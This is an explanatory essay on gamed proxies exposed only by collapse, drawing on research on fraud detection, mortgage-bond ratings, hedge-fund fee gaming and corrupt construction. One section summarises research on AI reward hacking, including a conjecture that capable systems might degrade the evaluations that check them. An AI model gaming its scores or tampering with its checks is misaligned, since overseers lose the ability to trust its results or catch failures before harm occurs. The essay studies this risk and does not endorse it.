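# Gamed measures exposed only by collapse, and what AI changes

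## How gamed measures are found out, and why collapse comes last

Organisations use measures to judge many things they cannot observe directly. Lenders use credit ratings to judge whether borrowers will repay, and school boards use test scores to judge what children have learned. Once money or careers depend on such a measure, some people find ways to raise it without improving what it is meant to track. This pattern is known as Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Often a colleague complains or an auditor notices odd numbers, which ends the gaming. But some gaming passes every check, and people discover it only when loans default, a bridge falls or savers cannot withdraw their money.

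Suppose a town requires a yearly safety certificate for every lift, and building owners pay an inspector a fee for each lift that passes and nothing for one that fails. The certificate is the *proxy*. The *underlying outcome* is whether the brakes would hold if a cable snapped. In 2020 the inspector stops testing the brakes but keeps signing certificates. This is *gaming*, because the pass rate goes up without any lift becoming safer. An inspector who sincerely thinks the brake test is a waste of time games the measure just as much as one who means to deceive.

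Meanwhile the brakes wear down, and the wear missing from the certificates is the *hidden loss*. In 2026 a cable snaps and the brakes fail. The snapped cable is only the *trigger*, since the brakes were already worn. Investigators take another year to establish that nobody had tested the brakes since 2020. The *lag*, the time from the start of gaming to its exposure, is therefore seven years, with six until the collapse and one more until a correct diagnosis.

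### The usual routes of discovery

Several things could have stopped the inspector before 2026. They come here in rough order of timing, though any of them can arrive late.

An assistant might have reported the gaming. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases that companies didn't disclose themselves, more than any other group. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged being fired, quitting under duress or losing responsibilities as a result. Money makes some difference. In healthcare, where informants can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, against 14% in other industries. A tip also requires someone who knows what is going on and thinks it wrong, and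 there may be no such person in a trade where everyone signs in the lobby.

Auditors exposed only about 10% of the same cases, even though audits should catch what insiders keep quiet about. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, exposed 7%. Auditors have a poor incentive to report fraud, since half of those who blew the whistle lost the client soon afterwards, compared with about 15% of those who did not expose a fraudulent client.

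The lift inspector has a close real counterpart in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, sent independent teams to repeat the measurements and found that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. The price of an audit was often less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors had probably not taken them. For a random half of 473 plants, the researchers then assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a common pool and rechecked a sample of their readings. In the second year they also tied pay to accuracy. False passes fell by 80%, and the plants cut their emissions. Auditors who worked for both groups of plants at the same time reported more honestly where the new rules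 applied. It is unclear which of the changes caused the improvement, but the old audits evidently failed because auditors had no reason to tell the truth, not because they lacked skill.

Statistical checks do not depend on anyone's honesty. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, searched the test answers of Chicago schoolchildren for classes whose scores jumped one year and stalled or fell the next, and whose answer sheets showed odd patterns, such as identical blocks of answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5% of classrooms a year. Then they altered some answers themselves and ran the check on the altered data. The check missed many instances of moderate cheating, especially where the alterations avoided long runs of consecutive questions. A check of this kind finds gaming that leaves a trace in the data, and an inspector who fails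 one lift in twenty just to look credible leaves very little trace.

A second instrument can expose gaming if whoever is gaming the first does not control it. Some American air-quality monitors run only one day in six, on a fixed schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data to show that the air over monitored areas was significantly worse on the days when the monitors were off. An audit of the monitors' own readings could not have revealed this, because they include no off days. But people adopt proxies precisely where the real thing is hard to observe. A satellite can measure haze on any day, but nobody can observe in advance how a brake will behave in an emergency or how a loan will perform in the next recession, although a realistic test may give some idea.

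The failure of the outcome itself is the last thing to expose gaming, almost by definition, because tips, audits and measurements can all expose it before the outcome fails. If gaming lasts until then, either those checks missed it or somebody ignored the warning. The cases that collapse exposes therefore overrepresent the gaming that was hardest to see or least welcome to hear about. Dyck and colleagues come closest to counting these cases. In their sample of frauds, companies disclosed about 30% themselves, and the vast majority of those disclosures followed a change of management or an economic or financial crisis that forced a restructuring.

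### What fraud investigators find

The fullest counts of how deception comes to light concern occupational fraud, in which people enrich themselves at their employer's expense. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys investigators about it every two years. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases. A tip was the first sign of fraud in 43% of them, internal audit in 15%, management review in 13% and external audit in 2%. The report's list of detection methods has no entry for the collapse of whatever the fraud was damaging.

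The median fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. Surveillance and automated monitoring were quicker, at 6 and 7 months, but between them they made only about one discovery in twenty. Frauds that came to light through a call from the police had run for 24 months. Losses rose steadily with duration:

| Time before detection | Median loss (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 40,000 |
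| 7–12 months | 100,000 |
| 13–18 months | 150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 250,000 |
| 37–48 months | 429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 800,000 |
| Over 60 months | 1,115,000 |

Part of the rise in the table reflects who was stealing, so the table does not show how a single fraud grows over time. Owners and executives steal more and hide it longer. Their schemes ran for a median of 23 months and cost $475,000, compared with 8 months and $50,000 for ordinary employees.

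Most of these cases are also plain theft and involve no proxy. The category closest to gaming is financial statement fraud, in which someone falsifies the accounts that investors and lenders rely on. It made up only 6% of cases and lasted a median of 24 months, twice the overall median. Its median size of $1 million measures the misstatement in the accounts, not money lost.

A larger limitation is that the data cover only discovered frauds. ACFE asked each investigator for the largest case they had recently worked on, and accepted only completed investigations in which the investigator was reasonably sure who the culprit was. The twelve-month figure is therefore how long these frauds ran before someone discovered them, and the table omits any scheme that nobody yet suspects, even one in its fifteenth year.

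### How much stays hidden

The fall of Arthur Andersen made it possible to estimate how many corporate frauds go undetected. Andersen was one of the five biggest accounting firms and audited roughly a fifth of large listed American companies, including the energy company Enron. When the Enron scandal brought Andersen down after late 2001, its clients, most of which had nothing to do with Enron, had to find new auditors, who were anxious not to inherit a scandal. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also searched these companies for another scandal.

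Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and surfaced between then and the end of 2003, so that fear of the new scrutiny could not have affected the decision to cheat. The estimate is then a simple ratio:

share of fraud normally detected = rate of fraud found at other companies ÷ rate of fraud found at former Andersen clients

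If searchers found one fraud per hundred ordinary companies and three per hundred former Andersen clients, ordinary scrutiny would catch one fraud in three.

The ratio assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other auditors' clients, and that the heightened scrutiny caught every fraud at the former clients. A comparison of eight indicators for 1998 to 2000 found no sign of extra fraud among Andersen's clients, despite the firm's reputation. The second assumption is surely too strong. If some frauds escaped even then, the share that ordinary scrutiny catches is lower than the estimate.

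Their best figure is 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which means that about two-thirds of corporate fraud normally goes undetected. They also estimate that 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with an interval from 7 to 14%.

The estimate depends on how fraud is defined, ranging from 0.29 for frauds that auditors detected to 0.52 for SEC enforcement cases, and the auditor figure rests on just 21 frauds. The cases are allegations that ended in settlements or corrected accounts, and seldom in a verdict. But Dyck and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the panic had passed, and found no significant difference between the two groups. If the scandal had only brought forward discoveries that were coming anyway, the former Andersen clients should have had fewer frauds left to find. The exact fraction is uncertain,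 but it seems fairly safe to conclude that a large share of fraud goes undetected.

Some managers stop the fraud in time, and a good year may cover the shortfall in the accounts, so it does not follow that two-thirds of frauds end in collapse. Other companies may fail without anyone learning why.

### What counts as exposure by collapse

*Exposure by collapse* requires that the underlying outcome fails, that people can see it has failed, and that someone traces the failure to the gaming. Any of these can be missing. If no cable ever snaps and the owner replaces the lift in 2030, the inspector retires with a clean record. If the neglected brakes only cause a few more jolts and sprained ankles each year, the outcome has got worse, but no single event prompts an investigation. If the cable snaps and the inquiry wrongly blames the manufacturer, the inspector goes on signing certificates for other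 buildings.

Exposure by collapse, as defined here, means that the collapse came first. Enron does not qualify, because Dyck and colleagues credit its exposure to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, whose reporting came before the bankruptcy. Mortgage ratings before 2008 fit the definition better, because it took defaults to discredit them. Failures also differ in how visible they are. Nobody could overlook the fall of the motorway bridge in Genoa in 2018. At the other extreme, the AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which the measured numbers stay good while the world deteriorates, so visible failure may come very late or never.

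### The machine counterpart

Developers train many AI systems by scoring their output and adjusting the systems to score higher. *Reward hacking* means scoring well by a route the designers did not intend. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, connect it to a result that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991: people whose pay depends on measured tasks shift effort away from unmeasured ones. In the AI version, the evaluation covers only some of the qualities that matter in a piece of work. Wang and Huang prove that a system with limited effort, driven partly by the score, never puts more than the ideal effort into the uncovered qualities and typically puts in less. The proof assumes that the system maximises a weighted mix of the score and the designers' real aim, which may not be true of a given system. They also conjecture,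 with only a partial analysis, that sufficiently capable systems would move from gaming an evaluation to degrading the evaluation itself. In the lift example, this would be like moving from skipping the brake test to tampering with the gauge that the next inspector will use. That would weaken the earlier routes of discovery and leave more gaming to be exposed by collapse.

When only a collapse exposes gaming, what determines how long the collapse takes to come, how much is lost by then and what anyone can still recover? Would AI systems that optimise measurable targets make such collapses later or earlier, larger or smaller, or leave no visible collapse at all?

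## What mortgage defaults exposed about credit ratings

A credit rating is a letter grade for the risk that a bond will not be repaid in full, and AAA is the top grade. Between 2001 and 2007, rating agencies gave AAA to most of the value of securities made from American subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records. When many of those borrowers stopped paying, the agencies downgraded thousands of the securities within months, and several large banks and insurers failed or needed rescue. This is probably the best-known case of a proxy that looked sound until the underlying outcome failed. But many of the AAA bonds were repaid almost in full, which makes it harder to say what the defaults exposed.

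### How risky loans became AAA bonds

An investment bank would put a few thousand mortgages into a trust, which sold bonds that paid out whatever the borrowers paid in. These mortgage-backed securities came in layers called *tranches*. Repayments went to the top tranche first and losses fell on the bottom tranche first, so the owner of the top tranche lost nothing until defaults had used up everything beneath it. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010), in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, measure this cushion in the way the industry does, as "subordination":

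subordination below AAA = 1 − (face value of AAA bonds ÷ face value of all mortgages in the pool)

A pool of $1 billion in mortgages with $850 million of AAA bonds has subordination of 15%. Riskier loans need more subordination. To decide how much, an agency simulated many paths of house prices and interest rates, estimated the defaults on each path, and then used judgement to adjust the result. Agencies typically rated 80 to 95% of a deal AAA. The average was 82.4% for subprime deals and 93.1% for "Alt-A" deals, whose borrowers had better credit records but often gave little proof of their income.

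A pool of mediocre loans can legitimately support a very safe bond, as long as the loans do not all fail together.

A hypothetical pool contains 100 equal loans. Each has a 10% chance of default, and a loan that defaults repays nothing. A junior tranche absorbs the first 20 losses, and an AAA tranche absorbs any further losses. If the loans default independently, about 10 will default. The chance that more than 20 default, causing the AAA tranche to lose money, is about 0.08%, or one in 1,200.

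Now suppose the loans share a housing market. There is a 90% chance that prices hold up, in which case each loan has a 7% chance of default, and a 10% chance that prices fall, in which case each has a 37% chance. The average chance of default is still 10% (0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 37%). But if prices fall, about 37 loans fail, which wipes out the junior tranche, and the AAA tranche loses 17 of its 80. The chance of a loss on the AAA tranche is now about one in ten. An agency that assumed independence would have got the average default rate right but understated the risk to the AAA tranche by a factor of more than a hundred. Its record would look perfect as long as house prices held up.

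The error grows if somebody repackages the tranches. Suppose one thin tranche of the pool absorbs only the 16th to 20th losses. If the mortgages default independently, it has about a 4% chance of losing anything. A bank combines such tranches from 100 different pools into a *collateralised debt obligation*, or CDO, and sells 80% of it as AAA. If the thin tranches fail independently, about four of them will take a loss, and the new AAA tranche is almost certain to lose nothing. But if house prices fall everywhere, nearly all the thin tranches lose everything, and so does the new AAA tranche.

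Real CDOs were close to this. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) examined 534 CDOs from 2005 to 2007 that held other securities of this kind. On average, about 70% of their contents were securities based on home loans, and another 19% were pieces of other CDOs backed by housing. About three-quarters of the contents dated from 2005 and 2006. A CDO with 150 different securities could therefore still depend almost entirely on American house prices.

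### Who paid and who needed the grade

The banks that assembled the deals also paid for the ratings. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and then buy only the most favourable, a practice known as rating shopping. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the three largest agencies' combined annual revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007. Most of the increase came from complex securities. At the peak, Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating them, compared with 32% from corporate bonds. Eric Kolchinsky, a former managing director there, testified in 2010 that Moody's "could not turn a deal down". ThinkAdvisor's *Financial Crisis Committee Grills Moody's on Ratings Failures* (2010) reported that managers' performance evaluations depended on their market share.

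Buyers had their own reasons to want a generous grade. Benmelech (2010), in a short article also called *The Credit Rating Crisis*, explains that regulators let banks, insurers and brokers hold less capital against highly rated assets, and that pension funds faced limits on what they could buy. Only about 1% of corporate bonds were AAA, so investors who needed that grade had few alternatives to mortgage securities. AAA mortgage securities also paid more interest than corporate bonds with the same rating. A fund manager could therefore earn more while obeying every rule, and had little to gain from asking whether a security deserved its rating.

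### Signs of inflation before the crash

If the agencies had kept to one standard, riskier pools would always have had thicker cushions. Ashcraft and colleagues tested this on 3,144 subprime and Alt-A deals from 2001 to 2007, which contained 12.1 million loans and made up nearly 90% of all such deals. To avoid using hindsight, they estimated a simple default model for each half-year from data that ended three months before it began. An agency rating a deal in early 2006 could have run much the same model on the same data. They then compared each deal's actual cushion with the cushion expected from its predicted defaults, insurance and other protections.

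The agencies became stricter from 2001 to the end of 2004. From the start of 2005 to mid-2007, the loans grew much riskier while the cushions stayed about the same. Adjusted for risk, the cushion shrank by 13 percentage points for subprime deals and 3 points for Alt-A deals. Slower growth in house prices accounts for about half the decline. Standards fell even with house-price growth held constant, so the decline was not just a result of agencies looking past a temporary slowdown, which they could reasonably have done.

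Deals with many low-documentation loans, in which borrowers simply stated their income, did worse than their ratings implied. This was true across the whole period, including the years before the boom, and public data showed it before the crisis. A statistical check like the one Jacob and Levitt ran on Chicago's test scores could have found the problem in time. Anyone who did find it evidently had too little influence to change the ratings.

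Rating standards might have fallen for innocent reasons, so He, Qian and Strahan (2011), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, looked for signs of commercial pressure from large issuers, which can bring an agency a lot of business or take it away. They compared tranches from large and small issuers between 2000 and 2006, measuring size by market share in the previous year. In the boom years of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded a yield spread (the extra interest above a benchmark rate) about 10% higher on large issuers' tranches than on similar tranches with the same rating from small issuers. There was no significant difference in other years. By April 2009, the prices of large issuers' boom-year tranches had also fallen about 10% further than the prices of small issuers' tranches.

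During the boom, AAA tranches from large issuers yielded roughly 0.15 percentage points more than those from small issuers, so some investors evidently suspected that a large issuer's AAA was worth less. This counts against the idea that only defaults exposed the ratings, but nobody who expected a crash would have accepted so little extra yield. The price evidence is also weaker for AAA tranches than for the rest, because the gap in their later prices does not hold up after controlling for fixed differences between issuers.

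Some issuers also appear to have shopped for ratings. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if their issuers had picked the most lenient agency. But more than 80% of tranches had two or three ratings, so shopping can explain only part of what went wrong.

### From the first failures to the mass downgrades

House-price growth peaked at the end of 2005 and then dropped sharply. Subprime lenders began to fail late in 2006. Ownit Mortgage Solutions closed that December, and New Century, one of the largest, filed for bankruptcy in April 2007. The agencies kept rating new deals. In the first week of July 2007, Standard & Poor's (S&P) issued more than 1,500 new ratings on mortgage securities, almost as many as in an average month that spring. Moody's issued about 675 between 5 and 11 July, nearly double its weekly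 average in June. Senate investigators later asked whether the agencies had rushed these ratings to collect the fees before the market closed, though the timing alone does not prove that they did.

The downgrades began that same month. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the two agencies downgraded hundreds of subprime securities over a few days in July. Moody's began downgrading CDOs in October. On a single day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. If the gaming began when risk-adjusted standards started to slip in early 2005, the first mass downgrades came about two and a half years later.

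Benmelech and Dlugosz count 36,346 tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and the first nine months of 2008, nearly a third of them AAA. The count covers all layered securities, but 64% of the downgrades were to securities backed directly by home loans. The cuts were also unusually deep, averaging 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008, where five notches separate AAA from a plain A. The average cut to a corporate bond never exceeded 1.8 notches, even during the wave of corporate bankruptcies in 2001 and 2002. Phil Angelides, who chaired the official inquiry into the crisis, said Moody's later downgraded 83% of the $869 billion in mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Warren Buffett Testifies at FCIC Hearing* (2010).

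The downgrades themselves did damage. They prompted owners to sell securities that had lost investment-grade status, and the market for new subprime securities collapsed. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that Senate staff considered the mass downgrades, perhaps more than any other single event, "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis". So many rules and contracts depended on the ratings that correcting them suddenly was itself a shock. That makes it harder to tell how much of the loss came from bad loans and how much from the sudden downgrades.

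### How much the AAA securities lost

*Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* (2018), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, summarises a study of losses on these securities by the economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig. They followed the securities from 8,615 deals, made between 1987 and 2008 without a US government agency guarantee, to the end of 2013. Almost 87% of the securities were initially rated AAA. They counted a loss only when holders received less than originally promised, so a fall in the market price did not count if the bond kept paying.

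| Securities | Loss by the end of 2013 |
|---|---|
| All mortgage securities in the study | about 6.5% (under $350 billion) |
| All AAA securities | about 2.3% |
| Subprime AAA securities | 0.42% |
| Securities rated below investment grade | over 50% |

Three-quarters of the AAA securities had practically no losses. The subprime AAA securities, which people usually blame for the crisis, did better than AAA mortgage securities in general, and those issued between 2006 and 2008 did no worse than earlier ones. If a rating is a forecast of repayment, most of these forecasts were accurate, even in the worst housing crash since the 1930s.

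This finding seriously weakens the usual story and shows a flaw in the most quoted evidence, the downgrades. A downgrade is only a revised forecast by the same agency, and an agency that was too optimistic in 2006 could be too pessimistic in 2008. The 83% that Angelides cited and the 75% with practically no losses cover different sets of securities, but even the same bond can lose its AAA rating and then pay in full.

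The fall in standards that Ashcraft and colleagues measured can also be real. The cushions of 2007 were too thin for their loans by the standards of 2004, but they may still have been thick enough to protect the AAA tranches. The cushion averaged 17.6% in subprime deals and 6.9% in Alt-A deals, which may be why the subprime AAA tranches held up better even though their borrowers were riskier.

There is still some reason to doubt the ratings. A loss of 2.3% is a lot for a grade that investors treated as nearly riskless. The repayments also came during a public rescue in which the Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero and bought mortgage bonds on a huge scale. Nobody knows how the same securities would have done without it. Ospina and Uhlig themselves conclude that a high fraction of the securities rated A or below had inflated ratings.

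Those lower grades made up a small part of the market, but they mattered more than their size suggests because banks built CDOs from them. Agencies set the cushions in a CDO directly from the ratings of the mortgage bonds inside it, so an inflated rating on a lower tranche helped create new AAA bonds. Ospina and Uhlig's figures cover the mortgage securities but not the CDOs. By early 2009 financial institutions had written down about $520 billion, and Benmelech and Dlugosz attribute $218 billion of that to CDOs made from other asset-backed securities. Write-downs made during a panic may overstate the final losses. Even so, the ratings failed most badly on these CDOs, as the example of the repackaged tranches would suggest.

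Whether the ratings failed also depends on what they were supposed to predict. S&P defined its ratings by the likelihood of default, and most AAA subprime tranches passed by that definition. Many owners, however, relied on being able to sell the bonds or borrow against them at short notice. Ashcraft and colleagues note that an index for AAA subprime securities issued in the second half of 2006 stood at 34% of face value at the end of October 2009. A pension fund that could wait until 2013 would have lost very little on a typical bond, while a bank that had to sell in 2009 might have lost most of its money. The defaults therefore exposed inflated ratings on the lower tranches and on the CDOs made from them. For the AAA subprime tranches, they exposed a fall in standards that cost patient holders little.

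### Gaming and honest error

In their defence, the agencies said they had made an honest mistake. Weill (2010), who had run the team that monitored Moody's mortgage securities, told the official inquiry in *Testimony of Nicolas Weill* that in early 2007 the firm believed these securities had sufficient protection. S&P's president, Devan Sharma, wrote in 2009 that the firm had used data back to the Great Depression and allowed for some fall in house prices, but not for one so steep. This defence is at least partly plausible, because the correlation error in the example above requires no bad faith, and an analyst in 2005 had no recent nationwide crash to learn from.

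Ashcraft and colleagues also mention an innocent explanation for their main result. Loans from 2001 and 2002 had defaulted early at a fairly high rate, and loans from 2003 to 2005 at a low one. If agencies simply reacted late to past defaults, they would have tightened their standards up to 2004 and loosened them afterwards, which is what they did. The rival explanation is that agencies relax their standards when fees are high relative to the damage a bad rating does to their reputation. This fits the decline in standards after 2005, when banks were issuing about 250 new deals a quarter, but it less clearly explains the earlier tightening. Ashcraft and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right.

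Other evidence is harder to explain as error. A mistaken model should be equally mistaken for every client, yet large issuers seem to have received better treatment, and only during the boom. Ashcraft and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang, who found that analysts' adjustments made an agency's published CDO ratings less accurate than the output of its own model. Frank Raiter, who had been in charge of mortgage ratings at S&P, testified that the firm repeatedly delayed a better model in 2004 and 2005 and never fully adopted it. He thought the new model would have made deals with the worst loans unprofitable. A company that earns fees from a mistaken model can be slow to replace it. The Senate staff report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* blames the drive for market share and pressure from banks as well as inaccurate models and a shortage of resources.

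Issuers could also game a model that its makers believed in. Benmelech describes CDO Evaluator, a tool that S&P gave to issuers. According to its manual, the software would show when a deal had "excess collateral" and how much the issuer could remove while keeping the rating. An issuer who followed this advice ended up with the least protection needed for the rating. If the model underestimated how often loans fail together, the cheapest AAA bonds to make were those for which the underestimate was largest. This was gaming even though nobody had to lie, because it produced more AAA bonds without making any loan safer.

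The CDOs that issuers produced suggest that many issuers designed deals to fit the agencies' rating models. Benmelech and Dlugosz studied around 4,000 tranches of CDOs that held corporate loans and found them remarkably alike. The loans had an average grade of about B, well below investment grade, yet more than 70% of the CDOs' value was initially rated AAA. Market convention might explain why the tranches had the same proportions, but it explains less well why the underlying loans were so similar. Evidence that agencies handed out their models is partly anecdotal, and no one has worked out how much of the ratings inflation came from error and how much from gaming. The two probably reinforced each other, since a flaw that would have done modest harm in a random set of deals did much more once issuers designed deals around it.

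### Ratings in private credit

Private credit now raises a similar question. It consists of loans that rarely trade, made by investment funds and other lenders outside the banking system. American life insurers have bought a lot of this debt. Rosanes (2026), in *US annuity boom fuels private credit surge that worries regulators*, put holdings of private, hard-to-sell bonds at $807 billion in 2025. As with mortgage securities, a better rating lets an insurer hold less capital. Some of the ratings are private, so outside analysts and short sellers cannot check them, and the debt seldom has a market price that might reveal doubts of the kind He and colleagues found.

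There is already some evidence that private-credit ratings are inflated. In June 2026, The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) reported on a study that concluded the ratings supporting a growing part of this $1.8 trillion market systematically understate risk.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the American states coordinate insurance supervision, is tightening its solvency rules for $1.2 trillion of insurers' private credit. *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the new checks focus on ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance. The association is also examining the credit risk of data centres, whose construction insurers are helping to finance (Lucas, 2026, *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure*). It rejects the charge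 that it has been too passive, and defended its record in a September 2026 reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren*).

Rated note feeders, a fast-growing arrangement, sell rated notes to insurers and invest the money in a private credit fund. The notes count as bonds, and insurers need less capital to hold them than to hold a direct stake in the fund. *Life insurers' fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning from Moody's that the credit risk in these structures is untested. Moody's competes with other agencies for rating work, so it is not a neutral judge, but the warning is reasonable because no general wave of defaults has yet tested private credit at its present size. Regulators could learn a good deal without such a wave by rating a large random sample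 of the loans again, much as the researchers in Gujarat repeated the pollution readings. The new ratings would still depend on an assumption about how many of the loans would fail together in a recession.

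## What sets the delay between gaming and collapse

Mortgage-rating standards began to slip about two and a half years before the mass downgrades. Other gaming ends in collapse within months, and some lasts half a century. Skill at hiding it explains part of the difference, but much depends on what triggers the collapse. A fund that has quietly insured other people against a market crash survives until the market crashes. A weak building stands until an earthquake, and a company that repays old lenders with new loans lasts until it can no longer borrow.

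### Waiting for a rare event

Investors in a hedge fund, a lightly regulated private investment fund, usually see its returns but not its holdings, so they judge the manager by the track record. Foster and Young (2007) proved in *The Hedge Fund Game* that a manager with no skill can copy any track record with a probability that is easy to calculate.

The trick is to sell insurance against something unlikely. Suppose the manager of a $100 million fund wants to beat the safe rate of interest by 10% this year. The manager sells 110 million contracts, each of which pays the buyer $1 if the stock market is below a certain level on a certain day. The manager chooses the level so that each contract sells for about 9 cents, which brings in $10 million. Leaving interest aside, the fund now holds $110 million, exactly enough to pay every buyer. If the market is above the level on that day, the contracts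 expire and the fund reports a 10% gain. If it is below, the buyers take all $110 million and the fund has nothing left.

A price of 9 cents for a possible dollar implies about a one-in-eleven chance that the dollar will be paid. The manager has a ten-in-eleven chance of holding $110 million and a one-in-eleven chance of holding nothing, so the average outcome is $100 million. The strategy has created no value, but in most years it makes the manager look talented.

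To repeat the trick, the manager has to survive every year in turn. If *x* is the factor by which a year's return beats the benchmark (1.10 for a year that beats it by 10%), then over *T* years:

probability of matching the record ≥ 1 ÷ (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

The formula gives a minimum because stocks tend to earn more than safe bonds, so the market falls below the chosen level no more often than the price of the contracts implies. At 10% a year, the chance of surviving five years is 1 ÷ 1.1⁵, or about 62%, and the chance of surviving ten is about 39%. A crash becomes as likely as not after ln 2 ÷ ln 1.1 years, which is about 7.3. The same arithmetic for other rates shows how much the delay depends on the size of the exaggeration:

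| Faked return above the benchmark, per year | Chance of surviving 5 years | Chance of surviving 10 years | Even odds of a crash after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91% | 82% | 35 years |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 14.2 years |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 7.3 years |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3.8 years |

A manager who fakes 2% a year will probably retire before anything goes wrong, so a long clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose 10 of every 100 managers can really beat the benchmark by 10% a year and the other 90 are imitators. After ten years, all 10 skilled managers and about 35 of the imitators are still in business. An investor who picks a manager with a perfect ten-year record has less than a one-in-four chance of getting a skilled one.

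The imitators earn well in the meantime. Hedge funds commonly charge 2% of the money they manage and 20% of any profit above a benchmark. Foster and Young calculate that an imitator who fakes 10% a year on a $100 million fund can expect to earn more than $40 million over ten years. A manager who truly delivers 10% earns more than $80 million.

### Why delayed bonuses do not help

A manager with no skill can still expect a large bonus even if it is held back until the fund closes and lost if the fund crashes. In Foster and Young's example, a fund that survives ten years of faked returns has grown to about $352 million on paper, and the bonus grows with it, which offsets the smaller chance of receiving it. Foster and Young put the expected bonus at $43.3 million, which seems to be a slip, because their formula gives the bonus of a fund that survives. Multiplying that figure by the 38.6% chance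 of survival gives an expected bonus of about $17 million. The manager also collects the 2% fee every year.

Penalties fail because any penalty harsh enough to keep out imitators also keeps out skilled managers. Suppose investors require the manager to deposit $10 million and forfeit it if the fund crashes within ten years. A skilled manager could have invested that $10 million privately and, at 10% a year above the safe rate, made an extra $15.9 million, so he will take the job only if the fees exceed that amount. An imitator, who has a 38.6% chance of collecting the fees and a 61.4% chance of losing the deposit, also breaks even at fees of $15.9 million.

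Making managers invest their own money in the fund does not separate the two groups either. An imitator's stake breaks even on average, and the imitator still collects fees. The imitator may also be able to offset the stake's risk with private bets outside the fund.

All of this assumes that managers care only about their expected earnings. Fear of ruin would put off some imitators, although Foster and Young point out that a cautious one could spread the risk across several funds with separate bets. The theorem shows that such imitation is possible, not how many managers practise it. Foster and Young cite Agarwal and Naik's finding that many stock-based hedge funds have returns like those from selling insurance against a market fall, but they note that this does not prove the imitation is deliberate. Some managers may sincerely believe that they can outsmart the market, though their investors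 lose just as much.

The published version of the paper, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), extends the conclusion to clawbacks, which force managers to repay past bonuses. Clawbacks and delayed bonuses will not stop the gaming unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategies. No pay scheme based on returns alone can separate skill from luck, because a skilled manager's returns and a lucky one's look identical until the crash, even though their holdings differ from the first day. An investor who sees that a fund has sold 110 million contracts on a market fall can work out what such a fall would cost before it happens. Managers can disguise the position with more complicated trades, so access to the holdings helps only if somebody competent examines them.

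### Waiting for an earthquake

A builder who leaves out half the steel from a concrete column saves money immediately, and nobody can see the difference once the concrete has set. *Corruption kills* (Ambraseys and Bilham, 2011) describes construction as a process of concealment because each stage of the work covers up the one before. In Taiwan, according to Geoscientist (2011), some tower blocks collapsed in the 1999 earthquake because builders had packed out the concrete walls with industrial margarine drums, which occupants had no way of knowing.

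Ordinary use seldom tests such a building, because its own weight and the people inside it put much less strain on it than an earthquake does. A few are so bad that they fall down without an earthquake, as one did in Shanghai in June 2009 and another in Delhi in November 2010. For the rest, the delay depends on local geology. If a damaging earthquake strikes a town once in 200 years on average, a building that stands for 50 years has about a 78% chance of never facing one. Most of the town's badly built buildings would be demolished before anyone discovered the cheating. The fund manager can influence the odds of a crash by choosing how much to exaggerate, but a builder can't affect when an earthquake strikes.

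In 2010 a magnitude 7 earthquake killed at least tens of thousands of people in Haiti, and another of the same magnitude killed nobody in New Zealand. To find out how far corruption explains such differences, Ambraseys and Bilham compiled a new catalogue of earthquake deaths from 1980 to 2010, using government reports and aid agencies' records. They separated deaths in collapsing buildings from deaths caused by tsunamis, landslides and fire. For corruption they used the campaign group Transparency International's index, which combines polls about how common bribery seems to be in each country.

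Poor countries tend to be more corrupt and also have less money for good materials, so a simple comparison would confuse the two causes. Ambraseys and Bilham therefore measured how much more or less corrupt each country was than its average income would predict. About 83% of deaths from building collapse occurred in countries that were more corrupt than predicted. Chile and New Zealand were less corrupt than predicted and had few deaths.

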